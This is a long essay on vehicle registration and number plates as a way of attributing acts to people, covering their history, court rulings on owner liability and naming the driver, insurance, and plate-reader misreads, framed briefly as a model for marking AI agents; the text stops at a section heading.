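# Vehicle registration and number plates as a way of attributing what machines do

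## How a number on a car came to identify its owner

A number plate, or license plate in the United States, displays a number that a public authority has assigned to a vehicle or its owner. The authority keeps a register that links each number to a vehicle and a person. Together, the plate and register let people trace a harmful act to the person or organisation answerable for it. Britain had 42.3 million licensed vehicles at the end of 2025, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle licensing statistics, United Kingdom* (2026). The system dates from the first years of the motor car and assumes that a person is driving, which is not true of driverless cars. Some people who worry about AI agents (AI systems that send requests, make purchases and take other actions with little step-by-step human direction) have proposed marking them in a similar way.

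On the evening of 3 November 2026 a car struck and killed a 64-year-old woman at a junction in Berkeley, California, and the driver left. Just before the crash, a stranger had met a man in a grey Kia Soul who was slurring his speech and said he had been drinking. As the man drove off, the stranger photographed the car, remembered part of its plate and called the police. Raguso (2026) reports the rest from court records in *Fatal hit-and-run*. Debris at the scene included a piece with a QR code that matched a 2023–25 Kia Soul. The police also used plate readers, which are cameras with software that turns images of plates into text, to follow the car towards San Rafael, over the Golden Gate Bridge and back to Berkeley. Officers stopped it on the interstate, and prosecutors have charged a 66-year-old man with vehicular manslaughter while intoxicated and with hit-and-run.

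A plate is useful in a case like this only if four conditions are met. The car must carry a mark that a bystander can see and remember, and in Berkeley even a fragment helped. Someone must read the mark and bother to report it. A register must connect the number with a person, and the law must be able to reach that person and hold them to account. The Berkeley police probably relied least on the register, since they caught the suspect driving the car. If he had got home and shut the Kia in a garage, the number and its register entry would have mattered much more.

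### Names before numbers

The earliest marks put a person's name on the vehicle, so they needed no register. According to Transportation History's *1893* (2019), a Paris police officer proposed registering the city's vehicles in 1749, mainly to keep better track of criminals, but Louis XV never acted on the proposal. In 1783 Louis XVI made coachmen fix metal plates with names and addresses to their carriages. The Paris police ordinance of 14 August 1893 extended the practice to motor vehicles. Each had to carry a plate that "shall never be hidden", showing the owner's name and address and the number from the owner's application for authorisation.

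People can read a name and address on a cart moving at walking pace but not on a car passing at speed, and France soon adopted something shorter. A decree of March 1899 required owners to register their vehicles with the local prefecture, giving the chassis number and their own name. A circular of September 1901 then introduced plates with up to three digits and a code for the district, according to the Archives départementales des Côtes-d'Armor's *Aide à la recherche sur les registres d'immatriculation* (2023), a guide to one department's old registers. According to the chronology in Orselli's *Il y a cent ans, la naissance du Code de la route* (2009), France made it an offence to flee an accident only in 1908, seven years after plates were introduced.

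American motorists first encountered registration in city parks, where they went for the good roads. According to Ott's *When Were License Plates Invented?* (2026), the Boston Park Commission issued a permit in 1898, and Philadelphia's Fairmount Park Commission handed out leather tags in 1900. New York followed with the first statewide law on 25 April 1901. It required owners to register with the state and show their initials on the back of the car in letters at least three inches high.

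Drivers were pleased with New York's registration law. *This Is Why Cars Have License Plates* (Fabry, 2016) quotes the New York *Tribune* as saying that one aim of the law was to stop towns from harassing car owners with local rules. After it passed, local authorities could no longer ban cars from their roads. Registration in New York therefore began as something like a bargain, in which motorists accepted an identifying mark in exchange for use of the roads.

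### Why initials failed

The scheme lasted two years. By April 1902 the state had issued 1,566 licences, and Fabry says the scheme failed because too many people had the same initials. Three letters make 17,576 combinations. If every combination were equally common, about 130 of those 1,566 motorists would have shared theirs with someone else. The real number would have been much higher, because some initials, such as J, are far more common than others, such as Q. The scheme would have failed anyway as the number of cars grew. New York had issued more than 105,000 registration numbers by late 1910, according to the collectors' site *American Pre-State License Plate History*, or about six for every possible set of three initials.

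Some owners also put up fake initials, and others displayed initials without ever registering, according to Untapped Cities' *The History of the New York License Plate*. Longer monograms would not have prevented this, because owners chose and made their own marks, and nothing on the car showed whether a mark was registered in Albany. Duplicate initials made cheating safer. An unregistered James Roberts could drive under the initials of a registered John Robinson, and a constable who checked the records would find J.R. there.

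In May 1903 the legislature replaced initials with numbers. Under the new law an owner filed a statement with a name, an address and a description of the car, paid a dollar and received a numbered certificate. The number went on the back of the car in black numerals on white, three inches high, with strokes half an inch wide. The Old Stone Fort museum has a leather pad that one owner used under both laws, with the initials J.E.R. on one side and the number 8553 on the other. The museum's page on the *Rambler License Plate* can only suggest from the initials that the car may have belonged to a John E. Roosevelt. A clerk with the state's records for those years could have identified the owner by looking up 8553.

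The change made each mark unique because the issuers could see which marks they had already used, whereas an owner painting letters on a tailboard could not tell which were taken. A country could have many issuers as long as each mark identified its issuer. In France, a district code distinguished one area's 257 from another's, and Britain soon let each county council number cars separately and put a sign for the council on the plate.

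New York had owners make their own plates until 1910, so anyone could display a number that belonged to someone else. Massachusetts addressed this problem in 1903 by becoming the first state to issue plates, which were made of iron covered with porcelain enamel. It had issued 3,241 by the end of that year and 26,207 by the end of 1907, according to the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles' *History of the License Plate*. By the start of 1918, all 48 states had registration laws.

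### The reasons lawmakers gave

The plainest American statement of why cars were registered is in the New York Appellate Division's decision in *People v. MacWilliams* (1904). A lower court had struck down the state's 1903 law because it exempted manufacturers and dealers from registering the cars they held for sale. In restoring the law, Justice Laughlin noted that many cars could exceed a mile a minute and weighed several tons. He wrote that making a car easy to identify would deter its operator from breaking the law, help the authorities enforce speed limits and let them hold the operator responsible after an accident. He explained that "from the number, the name of the owner may be readily ascertained", and that the authorities could then find the operator through the owner.

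That sentence describes two steps, a lookup and then an enquiry. A clerk can find the owner from the number by checking a book, although the statute had the book kept in alphabetical order, which didn't help someone who had only a number. Identifying the operator is harder because the owner has to know who was driving and be willing to tell, and the law of owner liability developed around that step. Laughlin also narrowed the dealers' exemption. He held that cars standing in a showroom needed no number but that any car on a public road did, whoever owned it. Under the broader reading, any car without a plate could have been a dealer's.

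In March 1903 an MP asked the British government in Parliament to have all motor cars marked, after a motorist had left a cyclist unconscious in hospital. The example was weak support for marking cars, because the minister could reply that the police had arrested the driver within hours (Hansard, 1903, the official record of debates). Sir Frederick Banbury made a stronger case that June, when he complained that motorists caused accidents and then drove off as if nothing had happened. He said that five men in a car had frightened a horse halfway over a hedge and had not stopped to help the servant driving the horse (Hansard, 1903).

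When Walter Long, the minister in charge, moved the government's bill that summer, he described his own encounter with a car, recorded in Hansard's *Motor Cars Bill*. He had been driving a horse-drawn carriage when a car came round a corner, nearly hit his horse and disappeared while he was calming the animal. He told the Commons that he was powerless under the existing law because he could not have said how fast the car was going. If it had carried a number, he said, he could have taken it down and summoned the owner.

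Long wanted more than help with accidents. His bill would have abolished the general speed limit, then twelve miles an hour, and relied on a broad offence of dangerous driving and a means of identifying offenders. He said most chief constables preferred this approach. Bystanders can read a car's number even when they cannot prove its speed. Several members thought identification was a poor substitute for the limit. In the June debate one of them, Nussey, had said it was no use recognising a car's number after the car had nearly killed you, and another wanted people on the road protected as well as offenders punished. They were right about the limits of a number, which helps after the event and prevents harm only to the extent that drivers expect somebody to take it down and somebody else to act on it.

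The UK Parliament's *Motor Car Act 1903* still provided for speed limits, but it also had councils assign "a separate number to every car". A driver involved in an accident had to stop and, if asked, give the registration mark and the names and addresses of the driver and owner. A driver who knowingly failed to do so could be fined ten pounds for a first offence and twenty for a second. The Act also made it an offence to forge a mark or let it become obscured, so Parliament evidently foresaw that some drivers would not want to be identified.

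### Plate, register entry and VIN

Three things identify a car, which people don't distinguish in everyday speech. The plate publicly displays a short number, large enough for a stranger to read. The register entry filed under that number describes the vehicle and names a person, usually called the registered owner in American law and the registered keeper in British law. A keeper is recorded as responsible for the vehicle but need not own it or even drive it. The vehicle identification number, or VIN, is a code, seventeen characters long on modern cars, that the manufacturer gives to one particular vehicle and that stays with it until it is scrapped.

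The VIN is too small to read from across a street, so it is of little use to a witness. It ties the register entry to a physical object, so that an official can check whether the car carrying a plate is the car in the record. Both founding schemes used an earlier form of it. The French decree of 1899 required the chassis number, and New York's 1903 law required the maker's name and the number of the vehicle. The QR code in the Berkeley debris was a weaker clue than either number because it identified only a model and a span of years, which a great many cars shared.

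Because the plate and the VIN are separate, a legislature has to decide what happens to the plate when the car is sold. In Britain the number normally stays with the car when its keeper changes, unless someone arranges to move a personalised number to another vehicle. The old French registers in the Côtes-d'Armor worked similarly, at least for the early 1950s. Each vehicle had its own line, and clerks recorded any resales on that line, so a reader could trace the car's successive owners.

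Massachusetts ties the plate to the owner. Under the state's current statute, a registration expires when the vehicle changes hands, but a seller who intends to transfer it to a newly acquired vehicle of the same type, with the same number of wheels, may drive the new vehicle under it until five o'clock on the seventh day. Frederick Tudor received the state's plate number 1 in 1903, and his family still held it as an active registration when the registry wrote its history more than a century later, presumably after a long succession of cars.

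If the number stays with the car, a late update to the record leaves it linked to the right vehicle but the wrong person. If the number moves with the owner instead, the person may be right, but the plate can end up on a vehicle that doesn't match the record, which looks to a police officer much like a stolen plate. This second design also relies on the seller to remove the plates.

### A truck sold in February

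William Stahl, who ran a trucking business in Cambridge, Massachusetts, died in November 1925. The administrator of his estate, John Stahl, lived in Maine and employed a man named Kaler to keep the business going until the trucks were disposed of. Kaler registered them for 1926 in the name of the estate. On 15 February 1926 the administrator sold Kaler one of the trucks. Kaler already had the truck, its plates and the registration certificate, and he promised to send the certificate to the registry with notice of the new owner, but he never did. On 1 May, still driving on the estate's plates, he collided with a car belonging to David Fulton.

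Fulton could find Kaler, who had been at the wheel. If Kaler had driven on and left Fulton with only the number, the register would have led Fulton to a dead man's estate and an administrator in another state, who had sold the truck 75 days earlier and had no idea that it was still running under the old registration. The entry was out of date because one certificate had not been posted, and the man who failed to post it was the one who stood to gain from being hard to find. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held in *Fulton v. Kaler* (1930) that the administrator was not liable for the damage. That was fair to him, but it means that an outdated entry can lead to somebody who owes nothing.

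An owner's address can also change without a sale. New York law gives owners ten days to report a new address, according to the New York State Senate, so the register can be wrong for that long without anyone having broken the law. The Department for Transport has estimated that under 2% of British vehicle records contain an error in one of the variables it uses for statistics. That rate is low, but it does not show how often the name and address are out of date.

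A roadside survey indicates how often sales leave vehicles without a recorded keeper. For the British government's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023), cameras at 269 sites recorded plates in June and early July 2023, and statisticians matched them to the register. Of the untaxed vehicles, 22% were "between keepers", meaning they had no current keeper on record, compared with 1% of the taxed ones. Only 1.3% of vehicles in traffic were untaxed, so these figures imply that roughly one passing vehicle in a hundred was between keepers. A fifth of the taxed vehicles had changed hands since the previous October.

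Such a count would not have included Kaler's truck. A vehicle counts as between keepers when the agency has been told of a sale but is still waiting for the buyer's details. If neither side reports the sale, the old keeper's name stays on the record, and the entry looks correct until someone needs to use it.

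## Who answers for what a car did

Even an accurate register entry does not show who was driving. After a hit-and-run in Austria, the victim correctly gave the police the car's make and number but could not identify the driver. The register led officers to the home of the registered owner, where they found the car outside. The Austrian courts convicted her son, who was not there and apparently had not slept there that night. In *Telfner v. Austria* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found that the courts had violated the presumption of innocence, because nobody had direct evidence of who was driving.

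Legislatures have dealt with this gap in three main ways. Some let a court presume that the owner drove unless the owner shows otherwise. Some adopt owner liability, which makes the owner pay the penalty no matter who drove. Others require the keeper to name the driver and punish a keeper who refuses. All three approaches assume a human driver, and the differences between them matter most to a keeper who was somewhere else at the time.

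| Rule | If the keeper names another driver | If the keeper says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption that the owner drove (St. Louis, until 2015) | The city may drop the case | A court can convict the keeper of the traffic offence |
| Owner liability (the Netherlands) | The keeper still pays | The keeper still pays |
| Duty to name the driver (Britain) | The police can pursue the person named | A court can convict the keeper of failing to name the driver |

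### Presuming that the owner drove

On 28 April 2016 a Kansas deputy sheriff, Mark Mehrer, ran the plate of a 1995 Chevrolet pickup through the state's database. The truck was registered to Charles Glover Jr., whose driving licence the state had revoked. Mehrer had seen no traffic offence and did not try to see who was driving, but he stopped the truck and found Glover at the wheel. Lee's *Court upholds stop of vehicle based on registered owner's having revoked license* explains that the courts had to decide whether Mehrer had "reasonable suspicion", the constitutional standard for a brief stop in the US. The Kansas Supreme Court thought he had only a hunch, but the US Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020).

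Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that Mehrer had drawn a common-sense inference. Other facts could have defeated it, such as seeing a woman in her twenties driving when the owner was a man in his sixties, but Mehrer had no duty to look for them. According to Saltzburg (2020), the majority in *Kansas v. Glover* also relied on a statistic that 75% of people with suspended or revoked licences keep driving. That figure supports the inference less than it seems to, because it measures whether such people ever drive, while Mehrer needed to know how often the driver of a passing truck is its disqualified owner.

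Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Ginsburg, doubted that common sense could settle the question. She agreed with the result because Kansas rarely revokes a licence except for serious or repeated driving offences, so Glover had a record of ignoring the rules. She would have viewed a suspension for unpaid parking tickets differently. She also thought the inference that the owner was driving would be weaker if the car had two registered owners, or if it was a family minivan rather than a Ferrari. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting alone, objected that the ruling excused officers from checking who was driving even when they could.

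Sotomayor had a point, since a glance through the windscreen takes little effort. But an officer who makes a roadside stop can partly correct a mistake about who is driving, because he sees the driver on reaching the window. When a city posts a ticket to the registered owner, nobody from the city looks at the driver.

St. Louis ran its red-light cameras on that basis. According to the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Sarah Tupper, et al. v. City of St. Louis, et al* (2015), a contractor's employees watched the videos and looked up the owner of any car that seemed to have run a light. A police officer then reviewed the video, and the city sent the owner a notice of a $100 fine with a photograph of the back of the car. The cameras did not photograph drivers. Under the city's ordinance, once the city proved the violation and the car's ownership, the court was to presume the owner was driving. An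 owner could contest this by naming the driver or giving some other reason in an "affidavit of non-responsibility".

Sarah Tupper and Sandra Thurmond, who had each received two notices, admitted that their cars had run the lights. They sued over the presumption and won. The city argued that it had shifted only the burden of production, meaning that an owner had to put forward some evidence. The court read the ordinance as shifting the burden of persuasion, because an owner had to convince the city or the judge that someone else was driving. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The driver's identity was an element of this offence, but the presumption meant that the city never had to prove it.

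Missouri treats breaches of city ordinances as partly civil, so the judges also had to decide whether the criminal rule applied. They compared the case with a 1973 case in which the same court had upheld a rule making owners responsible for parking offences. The parking penalty was a small fine, with no possibility of jail and no effect on the owner's licence or insurance. The court said a $100 fine is not small for many people, and running a red light also puts two points on a driver's licence. The ordinance therefore had to meet the stricter criminal standard, which it failed to do.

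None of the separate opinions defended the presumption. Judge Wilson dissented because the city had dropped its prosecutions, which in his view left nothing to decide. Judge Draper, joined by Judge Stith, agreed with the ruling but objected to a footnote about a companion case because he thought the ordinance there hid the same presumption. The footnote indicated that cities could avoid relying on the presumption by photographing the driver's face and proving identity from the picture. According to a survey response published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Hannibal kept red-light cameras at four junctions because its ordinance was worded differently.

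European law is more tolerant of presumptions, but it also limits them. In February 2003 a police radar in Austria recorded Claus Krumpholz's car at 181 km/h where the limit was 130. He refused to name the driver, and told the authorities that several people used the car, that he kept no record of them and that he had not been in Austria that day. The authorities dropped proceedings against him for failing to name the driver and convicted him of speeding instead, inferring from his silence that he had been driving. In *Krumpholz v. Austria* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to silence and of the presumption of innocence. Austrian law had no presumption that the keeper was driving and no rule of owner liability, and the tribunal had inferred his guilt without holding a hearing to question him.

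The inferences in Kansas and St. Louis were nearly the same and probably about equally reliable, but the authorities used them differently. If owners drive nine out of ten of the cars that a camera catches, a city that sends out a thousand tickets wrongly accuses a hundred people. A police officer can accept that error rate when deciding whom to stop, but a criminal court can't convict on it.

### Making the owner pay

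Owner liability avoids the problem by making the driver's identity irrelevant. In January 1998 somebody driving Joost Falk's car in the Netherlands failed to give way to a pedestrian at a crossing, and the authorities fined Falk 240 guilders (about €109). He gave the public prosecutor the driver's name and address, but the prosecutor replied that Falk still had to pay. Dutch law allowed Falk to recover the money from the driver, but he had since gone bankrupt and fallen out with the man, and he considered a claim hopeless. He lost in the Dutch courts, and in *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights rejected his application by a majority as manifestly ill-founded.

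One reason for the rule is that owners decide who uses their cars, and the Strasbourg judges described the Dutch law as making owners take responsibility for that decision. Another is that owners are better placed than the police to know who had the car, and so to recover the fine from that person. The Dutch justice minister told parliament that owners, rather than society, should bear the risk of failing to recover it.

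Another premise is that little is at stake. The maximum fine was then 750 guilders (about €340), and it did not go on a criminal record. The scheme excluded any offence that had caused injury or damage. The Dutch Supreme Court stressed that the state was only collecting the money from the owner, not blaming him for the driving. It added that the owner is the driver in the vast majority of cases, at least in private motoring, and that the police can stop few offenders. The rule does not apply where the police had a realistic chance to stop the driver.

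Falk's case weakens the second premise somewhat. He knew who the driver was and said so, but it made no difference. Under the Dutch rule, knowing who drove helps an owner only to get the money back, which Falk couldn't do. He also argued that fines sent by post taught drivers nothing, and that recorded offences had risen in the eleven years since the law came in. The rise proves little, since cameras and radar detected most of the offences and more equipment would find more of them. His complaint that the fines taught a lesson to the owner instead of the driver is harder to answer.

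The owner of a stolen car has lost control of it and usually has no idea who is driving, so lawmakers tend to make an exception to owner liability. A Dutch owner must show both that someone used the car against his will and that he could not have prevented it, so an owner who left the keys in the ignition might still have to pay. St. Louis allowed an owner to swear that the car or its plate had been stolen.

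A thief can also register vehicles in someone else's name. Lexploria, a legal database, includes the case of a Dutchman in whose name the vehicle agency registered 1,737 vehicles between November 1995 and March 1997, apparently after somebody showed it his stolen driving licence. He received tax demands and fines and was prosecuted for lack of insurance, all for vehicles he had never agreed to own. He controlled none of them, so the argument for owner liability did not apply to him, but an authority working from the register could not have known that.

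A rental firm has almost no control over a car once the customer drives off, but it knows who hired it because it holds a signed contract. The Dutch law exempts a firm that hires out a car for up to three months. The firm remains liable for longer hires, presumably because it then has a continuing relationship with the customer and can pass the fine on. Short rentals are probably the easiest of these cases to deal with, provided the authorities accept the contract and pursue the customer.

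A firm does control the keys to its pool cars, but it knows who had them only if someone wrote it down. A firm could therefore benefit from keeping no log, but British law removes most of that advantage. Under section 172 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* (1988), a company that cannot name the driver must show both that it kept no record of drivers and that its failure to keep one was reasonable. A court can also convict a director or manager who consented to the company's offence or caused it through neglect.

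The family car is the most common hard case. The owner controls it in theory, but in many households people take the keys without asking. When a notice arrives two weeks later, the family may not remember who drove to the supermarket. Owner liability works rather well here, because the household pays and can settle the matter among themselves. It is much harder to apply a rule that requires convicting a particular person, as the Austrian courts found with the car outside the mother's house.

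Owner liability works only while the penalty stays small. Penalty points record how a particular person drives, and in Britain twelve points within three years normally bring a driving ban. Giving owners points for another person's driving would mark them as dangerous even if they were not in the car, and the penalty would no longer be small. Owner-liability tickets therefore usually carry only a fine, such as New York's $50 camera fine.

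In Missouri, a city whose camera ordinance assessed points needed criminal proof of who was driving, and a city that left points out risked a challenge for ignoring state law. In *City of St. Peters, Missouri v. Bonnie A. Roeder* (2015), which the Supreme Court of Missouri decided on the same day as Tupper's case, a driver challenged an ordinance on the ground that it assessed no points when state law required them. Tupper had made the same complaint about St. Louis. A state legislature can solve this by creating a separate civil penalty for owners, which a city cannot easily do alone.

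Leaving out points weakens deterrence. Points accumulate, so each offence brings a driver closer to losing the licence, whereas a flat fine is the same for the twentieth offence as for the first. Anyone rich enough to ignore the fine can treat it as a charge for driving fast. An employee in a company van may never see the ticket. Since the authorities never learn who was driving, they cannot ban a persistently dangerous driver from driving, however many tickets are issued for the car.

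### Obliging the keeper to name the driver

Britain kept penalty points by requiring the registered keeper to identify the driver. When the police don't stop a driver at the time, they must send the keeper a notice of intended prosecution within 14 days, according to a law firm's guide, Hodgkinsons' *Failure to Provide Driver Information*. Section 172 then requires the keeper to say who was driving, and allows 28 days to answer a written demand. Anyone else the police ask must also give any information they have that might identify the driver. If the keeper names another person, the police can turn to that person. If the keeper admits to driving, the prosecution can use the signed reply as evidence in court.

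A keeper who is asked who was driving and fails to answer commits an offence. He has a defence if he can show that he did not know and could not have found out with reasonable diligence, so a family that cannot remember who was driving must prove that it tried to find out. There is a separate defence for someone who could not reasonably reply in time.

Two motorists challenged this duty at the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the state was forcing them to incriminate themselves. In April 2000, a speed camera caught Gerard O'Halloran's car at 69 mph under a temporary limit of 40. He replied to the police that he had been driving, then tried and failed to have the admission excluded from his trial. In June 2001, a camera caught Idris Francis's car at 47 mph in a 30 mph zone, and he refused to say who had been driving.

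The European Court of Human Rights found no violation in *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007), by fifteen votes to two. The court accepted that this was direct compulsion, and that it had found a violation in every earlier case where a state had used direct compulsion to get potentially incriminating information from a suspect. It gave several reasons for treating motorists differently. People who keep and drive cars have accepted a system of regulation that exists because cars can cause serious injury. The police may ask only one narrow question, and driving a car is not in itself a crime. The keeper has the defence of reasonable diligence, and the prosecution must still prove the rest of the offence.

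Judge Pavlovschi, dissenting, thought it obvious that admitting to driving a speeding car was a confession to speeding. The prosecution had no other evidence that O'Halloran was the driver. Pavlovschi also objected that the state was treating people suspected of minor offences worse than people suspected of murder, who may stay silent. He wrote that if millions of motorists broke a limit, the government should either give each of them a full criminal trial or stop treating the conduct as a crime. His legal point is stronger than his point about speed limits, since a limit that many drivers break can still save lives.

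Judge Myjer dissented on more practical grounds. He noted that other European countries caught speeding drivers without forcing anyone to speak, some by presuming that the owner was driving unless the owner proved otherwise. He argued that a state should not choose an unfair method when a fair one works. The British government, however, had argued that a single question intruded less on motorists than a presumption would. Eight years later, the judges in Missouri struck down the kind of presumption Myjer preferred. An American legislature that adopted a rule like section 172 instead would have to contend with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the state from compelling people to testify against themselves in criminal cases.

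The two men's sentences show a weakness in the duty to name the driver. O'Halloran, who answered, paid a fine and costs totalling £250 and received six penalty points. Francis, who refused, paid £1,000 but received only three points. Their speeds differed, so the comparison is rough, but a driver close to a ban could sensibly have preferred Francis's sentence. Hodgkinsons notes that refusing to name the driver now carries six points, which removes most of that advantage for ordinary speeding.

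Section 172's duty to name the driver applies to manslaughter by a driver as well as to speeding, but at the time of the judgment a keeper who stayed silent faced at most a £1,000 fine, points and possibly a driving ban. A keeper who had killed a pedestrian and driven off would do far better to say nothing. Parliament could raise the penalty, but the European Court of Human Rights had relied partly on it being "moderate and non-custodial", so a prison sentence for silence might not survive a challenge. In practice the police investigate a death using witnesses, phone records and forensic evidence, so the duty is most useful for offences too minor to justify a detective's time.

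Some keepers lie about who was driving. A fine is about the same whoever pays it, but the effect of penalty points depends on how many a driver already has. A driver with nine points will lose their licence on receiving three more, while a spouse with a clean record will barely notice them. In March 2003 a speed camera on the M11 caught a car belonging to Chris Huhne, later a British cabinet minister, who was close to a ban. His wife, Vicky Pryce, accepted the points for him. The lie came out only eight years later, after their marriage had ended. In 2013 a judge sentenced each of them to eight months in prison for perverting the course of justice.

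A keeper can also name someone who cannot deny being the driver. Marcus Einfeld, a retired Australian judge, avoided a speeding fine of A$77 in 2006 by telling a court that a visiting academic had been driving his car. A newspaper discovered that she had died three years earlier, and Einfeld went to prison for perjury. These cases are famous because the men were prominent. Nobody knows how often such lies succeed, because a successful one looks just like a truthful reply. Owner liability gives people little reason to lie about who was driving, since there are no points to avoid.

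### Finding someone who can pay

A person injured by a car needs money more than a conviction, and the owner is sometimes better able to pay than the driver. Several American states have made owners liable for crashes caused by people who drove with their permission. New York's rule covers anyone driving with the owner's express or implied consent. When such rules applied to rental firms, injured people could sue the company if the customer had no money.

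Congress ended this liability for rental and leasing firms in August 2005 with the Graves Amendment. Its text, in govinfo's *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*, protects a firm from liability for harm merely because it owns the car, as long as the firm itself was not negligent and committed no crime. A firm that knowingly rented to a drunk customer could still be liable. The protection applied to any lawsuit begun on or after the day the amendment became law, even if the crash had happened earlier. It covers harm to people and property, so on its face it does not apply to camera fines.

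The case for the amendment is that a rental firm cannot supervise its customers, so making it pay for their crashes punishes it for something it did not do. The objection is that the firm is in the best position to insure its cars and can spread the cost across all its customers, while the injured person had no say in who rented the car. Congress accepted part of this objection by letting states still set insurance requirements as a condition of registering a vehicle, and hold liable any rental firm that doesn't meet them. How much an injured person can collect therefore depends a good deal on the state's minimum cover, which in California is $30,000 for one person's injury or death.

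Compulsory insurance came well after number plates. Massachusetts was the first American state to require it of motorists in general, from the start of 1927. That was eight months too late for David Fulton, who after the earlier court case could seek damages only from the man who had driven into him. Britain passed its own law in 1930. Before insurance was compulsory, a victim could read the plate, trace the owner, prove who was driving and win in court, but still go uncompensated because the driver had no money.

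Insurance also makes it less important to know who was driving. British insurers list the vehicles they cover in a shared database, so a person with a plate number can find the insurer without first finding the driver. If a court awards damages, the insurer must generally pay them even when the policy did not cover the driver, and can try to recover the money afterwards. Since 2011 it has been an offence in Britain to be the registered keeper of an uninsured vehicle, unless the keeper has declared it off the road or another exception applies. The authorities can detect this offence by comparing the vehicle register with the insurance database, even if nobody has seen the car being driven.

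A victim can receive compensation even if nobody identifies the driver. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, founded in 1946 and funded by motor insurers, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. The money comes from other motorists' premiums, and the driver who fled pays nothing unless the police find him.

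## How cameras read plates and accuse the wrong driver

Owner liability, the duty to name the driver and the insurers' shared database all fail if the plate number is recorded wrongly. In 1903 a bystander wrote the number down, but now a plate reader often records it. The biggest American network makes hundreds of millions of readings a day, so even a rare mistake happens to someone daily.

A plate reader can miss a plate because of dirt, bad light or a driver who has deliberately covered it. This may let a wanted car go by, but it doesn't lead to a false accusation. The reader can also misread the plate and report another number. It can read the plate correctly but alert the police because the number should have been removed from the hotlist, the list of numbers that trigger an alert. Even when the reading and the hotlist are both right, the police can draw the wrong conclusion about the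 car or the person in it. Better cameras would reduce missed plates and misreads, but they would not fix outdated hotlists or careless investigations.

### From photograph to alert

The Oakland Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader Surveillance Impact Report* (2023) describes readers that each pair a colour camera with an infrared one, which works better in the dark. The background of a British plate is retroreflective (it sends light back towards its source), but the characters are not. An infrared image therefore shows dark characters on a bright panel, even at night.

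Software then searches the picture for the plate, typically by looking for a rectangle with many sharp edges inside it, and crops and straightens what it finds. Older programs cut the plate into separate characters and compare each with known shapes, while many newer ones use a neural network that reads the whole line at once. The result is a string of characters, usually with a confidence score for each. The software must also identify the issuing state or country from the plate's colours, layout and small print, because two American states can issue the same characters.

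The system then compares the string with the hotlists. The most important American one comes from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database to which police forces across the country add stolen cars and plates. Local forces also keep their own lists. If the string matches an entry, the computer in a patrol car displays an alert. Before stopping anyone, an officer is supposed to check that the photograph shows the number on the list and that the entry is still valid.

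Garrett Langley, chief executive of Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, described one safeguard in The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*. If the software's confidence is 99% for four characters but only 80% for the fifth, he said, Flock stores the image but sends no alert. He would not give the threshold. A rule like this filters out doubtful readings, along with some genuine matches, but it can't prevent a false alert when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong reading.

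### Screw caps and the wrong state

The most detailed evidence on why software misreads British plates is fairly old. Around 2012, in *Accuracy of Automatic Number Plate Recognition (ANPR)*, Rhead, Gurney and colleagues examined 700 misreads and attributed 72.6% to the screws and screw caps that hold plates on, and another 23% to marks on the plate. The law requires a white cap where a screw goes through the white background, so that people won't notice the screw. But white plastic absorbs infrared, so the cap appears as a black dot in an infrared image and can make one letter look like another.

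They then followed ten police vehicles whose plates began with OU and had a screw through the U. Over two months, cameras captured the plates 997 times, and the software misread 284 of those captures (28.5%). The researchers replaced the screws on five of the vehicles with ones half as wide, and only one of the next 359 readings was wrong. They had chosen plates that were likely to cause trouble, so 28.5% is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary traffic. But the test shows that the software can misread the same car's plate repeatedly, and a driver whose plate has a badly placed screw will not know that it is a problem.

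American police have stopped people because a plate reader got a single character wrong. In Española, New Mexico, a reader mistook the final 2 on a plate for a 7, and officers handcuffed a 12-year-old whose older sister was driving, according to a lawsuit described in CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*. In Toledo, Ohio, the software misread a 7 as a 2, and the police set a dog on the driver.

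In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, matched a family's Colorado plate to a stolen motorcycle from Montana. A glance at the alert should have been enough to catch the error here, because the family's vehicle was a minivan. Officers made a mother and her relatives, including a six-year-old girl, lie face down on hot pavement at gunpoint. The city settled for $1.9 million in 2024.

### What the accuracy figures measure

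Cameras over about 15,400 British traffic lanes were sending in 75 to 80 million readings a day, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport* (2023). The commissioner, Fraser Sampson, wrote that even 97% accuracy meant up to 2.4 million inaccurate readings a day, and warned that innocent motorists could receive penalty notices as a result. Where the authorities fine a vehicle's keeper by post, a misread plate can lead them to fine someone whose car was never there.

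Sampson calculated his 2.4 million from a 97% accuracy rate, and nobody had counted the errors. His predecessor as Surveillance Camera Commissioner had said only that he heard figures above 97% "being quoted", in *The long and winding road* (2017), a speech to a conference on plate readers six years earlier. He complained that the police did not properly know how many plates their cameras misread or missed, and he had asked the Home Office to find out.

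It is also unclear what the 97% measures. It could be the share of all passing plates that a camera reads correctly, or only the share of the software's readings that are correct, which leaves out plates the camera missed. Some suppliers might count characters instead of plates. Software that gets 99% of characters right will get all seven characters of a plate right only about 93% of the time. The share of alerts that are correct matters most to a driver, and none of these percentages measures it.

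The figures for Flock have the same problem. Flock claims its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 passing plates, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute is a public-interest law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their cameras. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* (2026) gives Flock's claim as 99%. Both percentages could be true if they measure different things. Flock makes about 20 billion readings a month, from which Jalopnik calculates 200 million mistakes and the institute well over a billion. The institute's figure is probably too high, because some of the missing 7% may be plates the cameras failed to capture, which produce no reading.

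Langley raised a better objection, that this kind of arithmetic does not give the false-positive rate, meaning how often Flock sends a wrong alert. He said that rate is the figure to worry about. Most misreads never set off an alert, because the wrong number is unlikely to be on a hotlist.

### Why rare errors can make up most of the alerts

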